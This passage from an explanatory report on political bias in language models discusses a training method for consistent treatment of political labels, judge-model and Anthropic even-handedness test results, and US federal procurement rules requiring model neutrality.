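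The training also scores each answer alone, against the judge's standard of balance or helpfulness, and never compares the two answers in a pair. If Gemini's right-wing examples were more extreme than its left-wing ones, the midpoint between them would be too far to the right, and the model would learn it. Phan and colleagues checked that the two examples in each pair were clearly different and leaned the right way, and found 97.6% of the pairs usable, but they didn't establish that the two were equally far from the centre.

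The main results came from GPT-5.5, which was not the training judge but used the same list of techniques. Phan and colleagues then repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across the four judges, sentiment consistency was 17% to 23% before training and 45% to 62% afterwards. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be specific to one judge, though all four could share a double standard. Ratings from a politically balanced group of people would be a stronger check. A label swap on the trained model would show whether it also judges politicians' conduct more evenly.

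### Tests of even-handedness

Anthropic tests whether a model gives equally good help to people on opposite sides of an issue. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair, for example, asks the model to argue for the Democratic approach to health care and for the Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. It separately records refusals and how often the model mentions opposing views.

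In a November 2025 test of even-handedness, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. A high score doesn't rule out other kinds of uneven treatment. When Phan and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-5.5, it scored 90%, but it scored 38% for sentiment consistency on their own benchmark.

The grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they could still share a bias. Some disagreements were about what counts as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer politely avoided the request or was much less persuasive than the other, while Claude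 marked those pairs as failing.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test built around realistic ChatGPT conversations. Phan and colleagues note that the test scores responses one at a time, so it is better suited to detecting slant than a double standard.

### US government rules

The US government requires political neutrality in language models that federal agencies buy, but hasn't set a standard test for it. A July 2025 executive order requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model that picked up a double standard from its raters might break the neutrality rule without breaking the ban on intentional bias, since nobody intended the double standard.

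Vought's (2025) memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its evaluations, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. The memo gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test, but doesn't require them or set a passing score. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves. It expires after two years unless the White House budget office extends it.

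Agencies have since applied the policy differently. In October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). By contrast, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, introduced a clause that month that drops the ban on partisan judgments and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

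But the clause also lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, which could include a label swap. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, so they will need a way to measure bias before and after each update.
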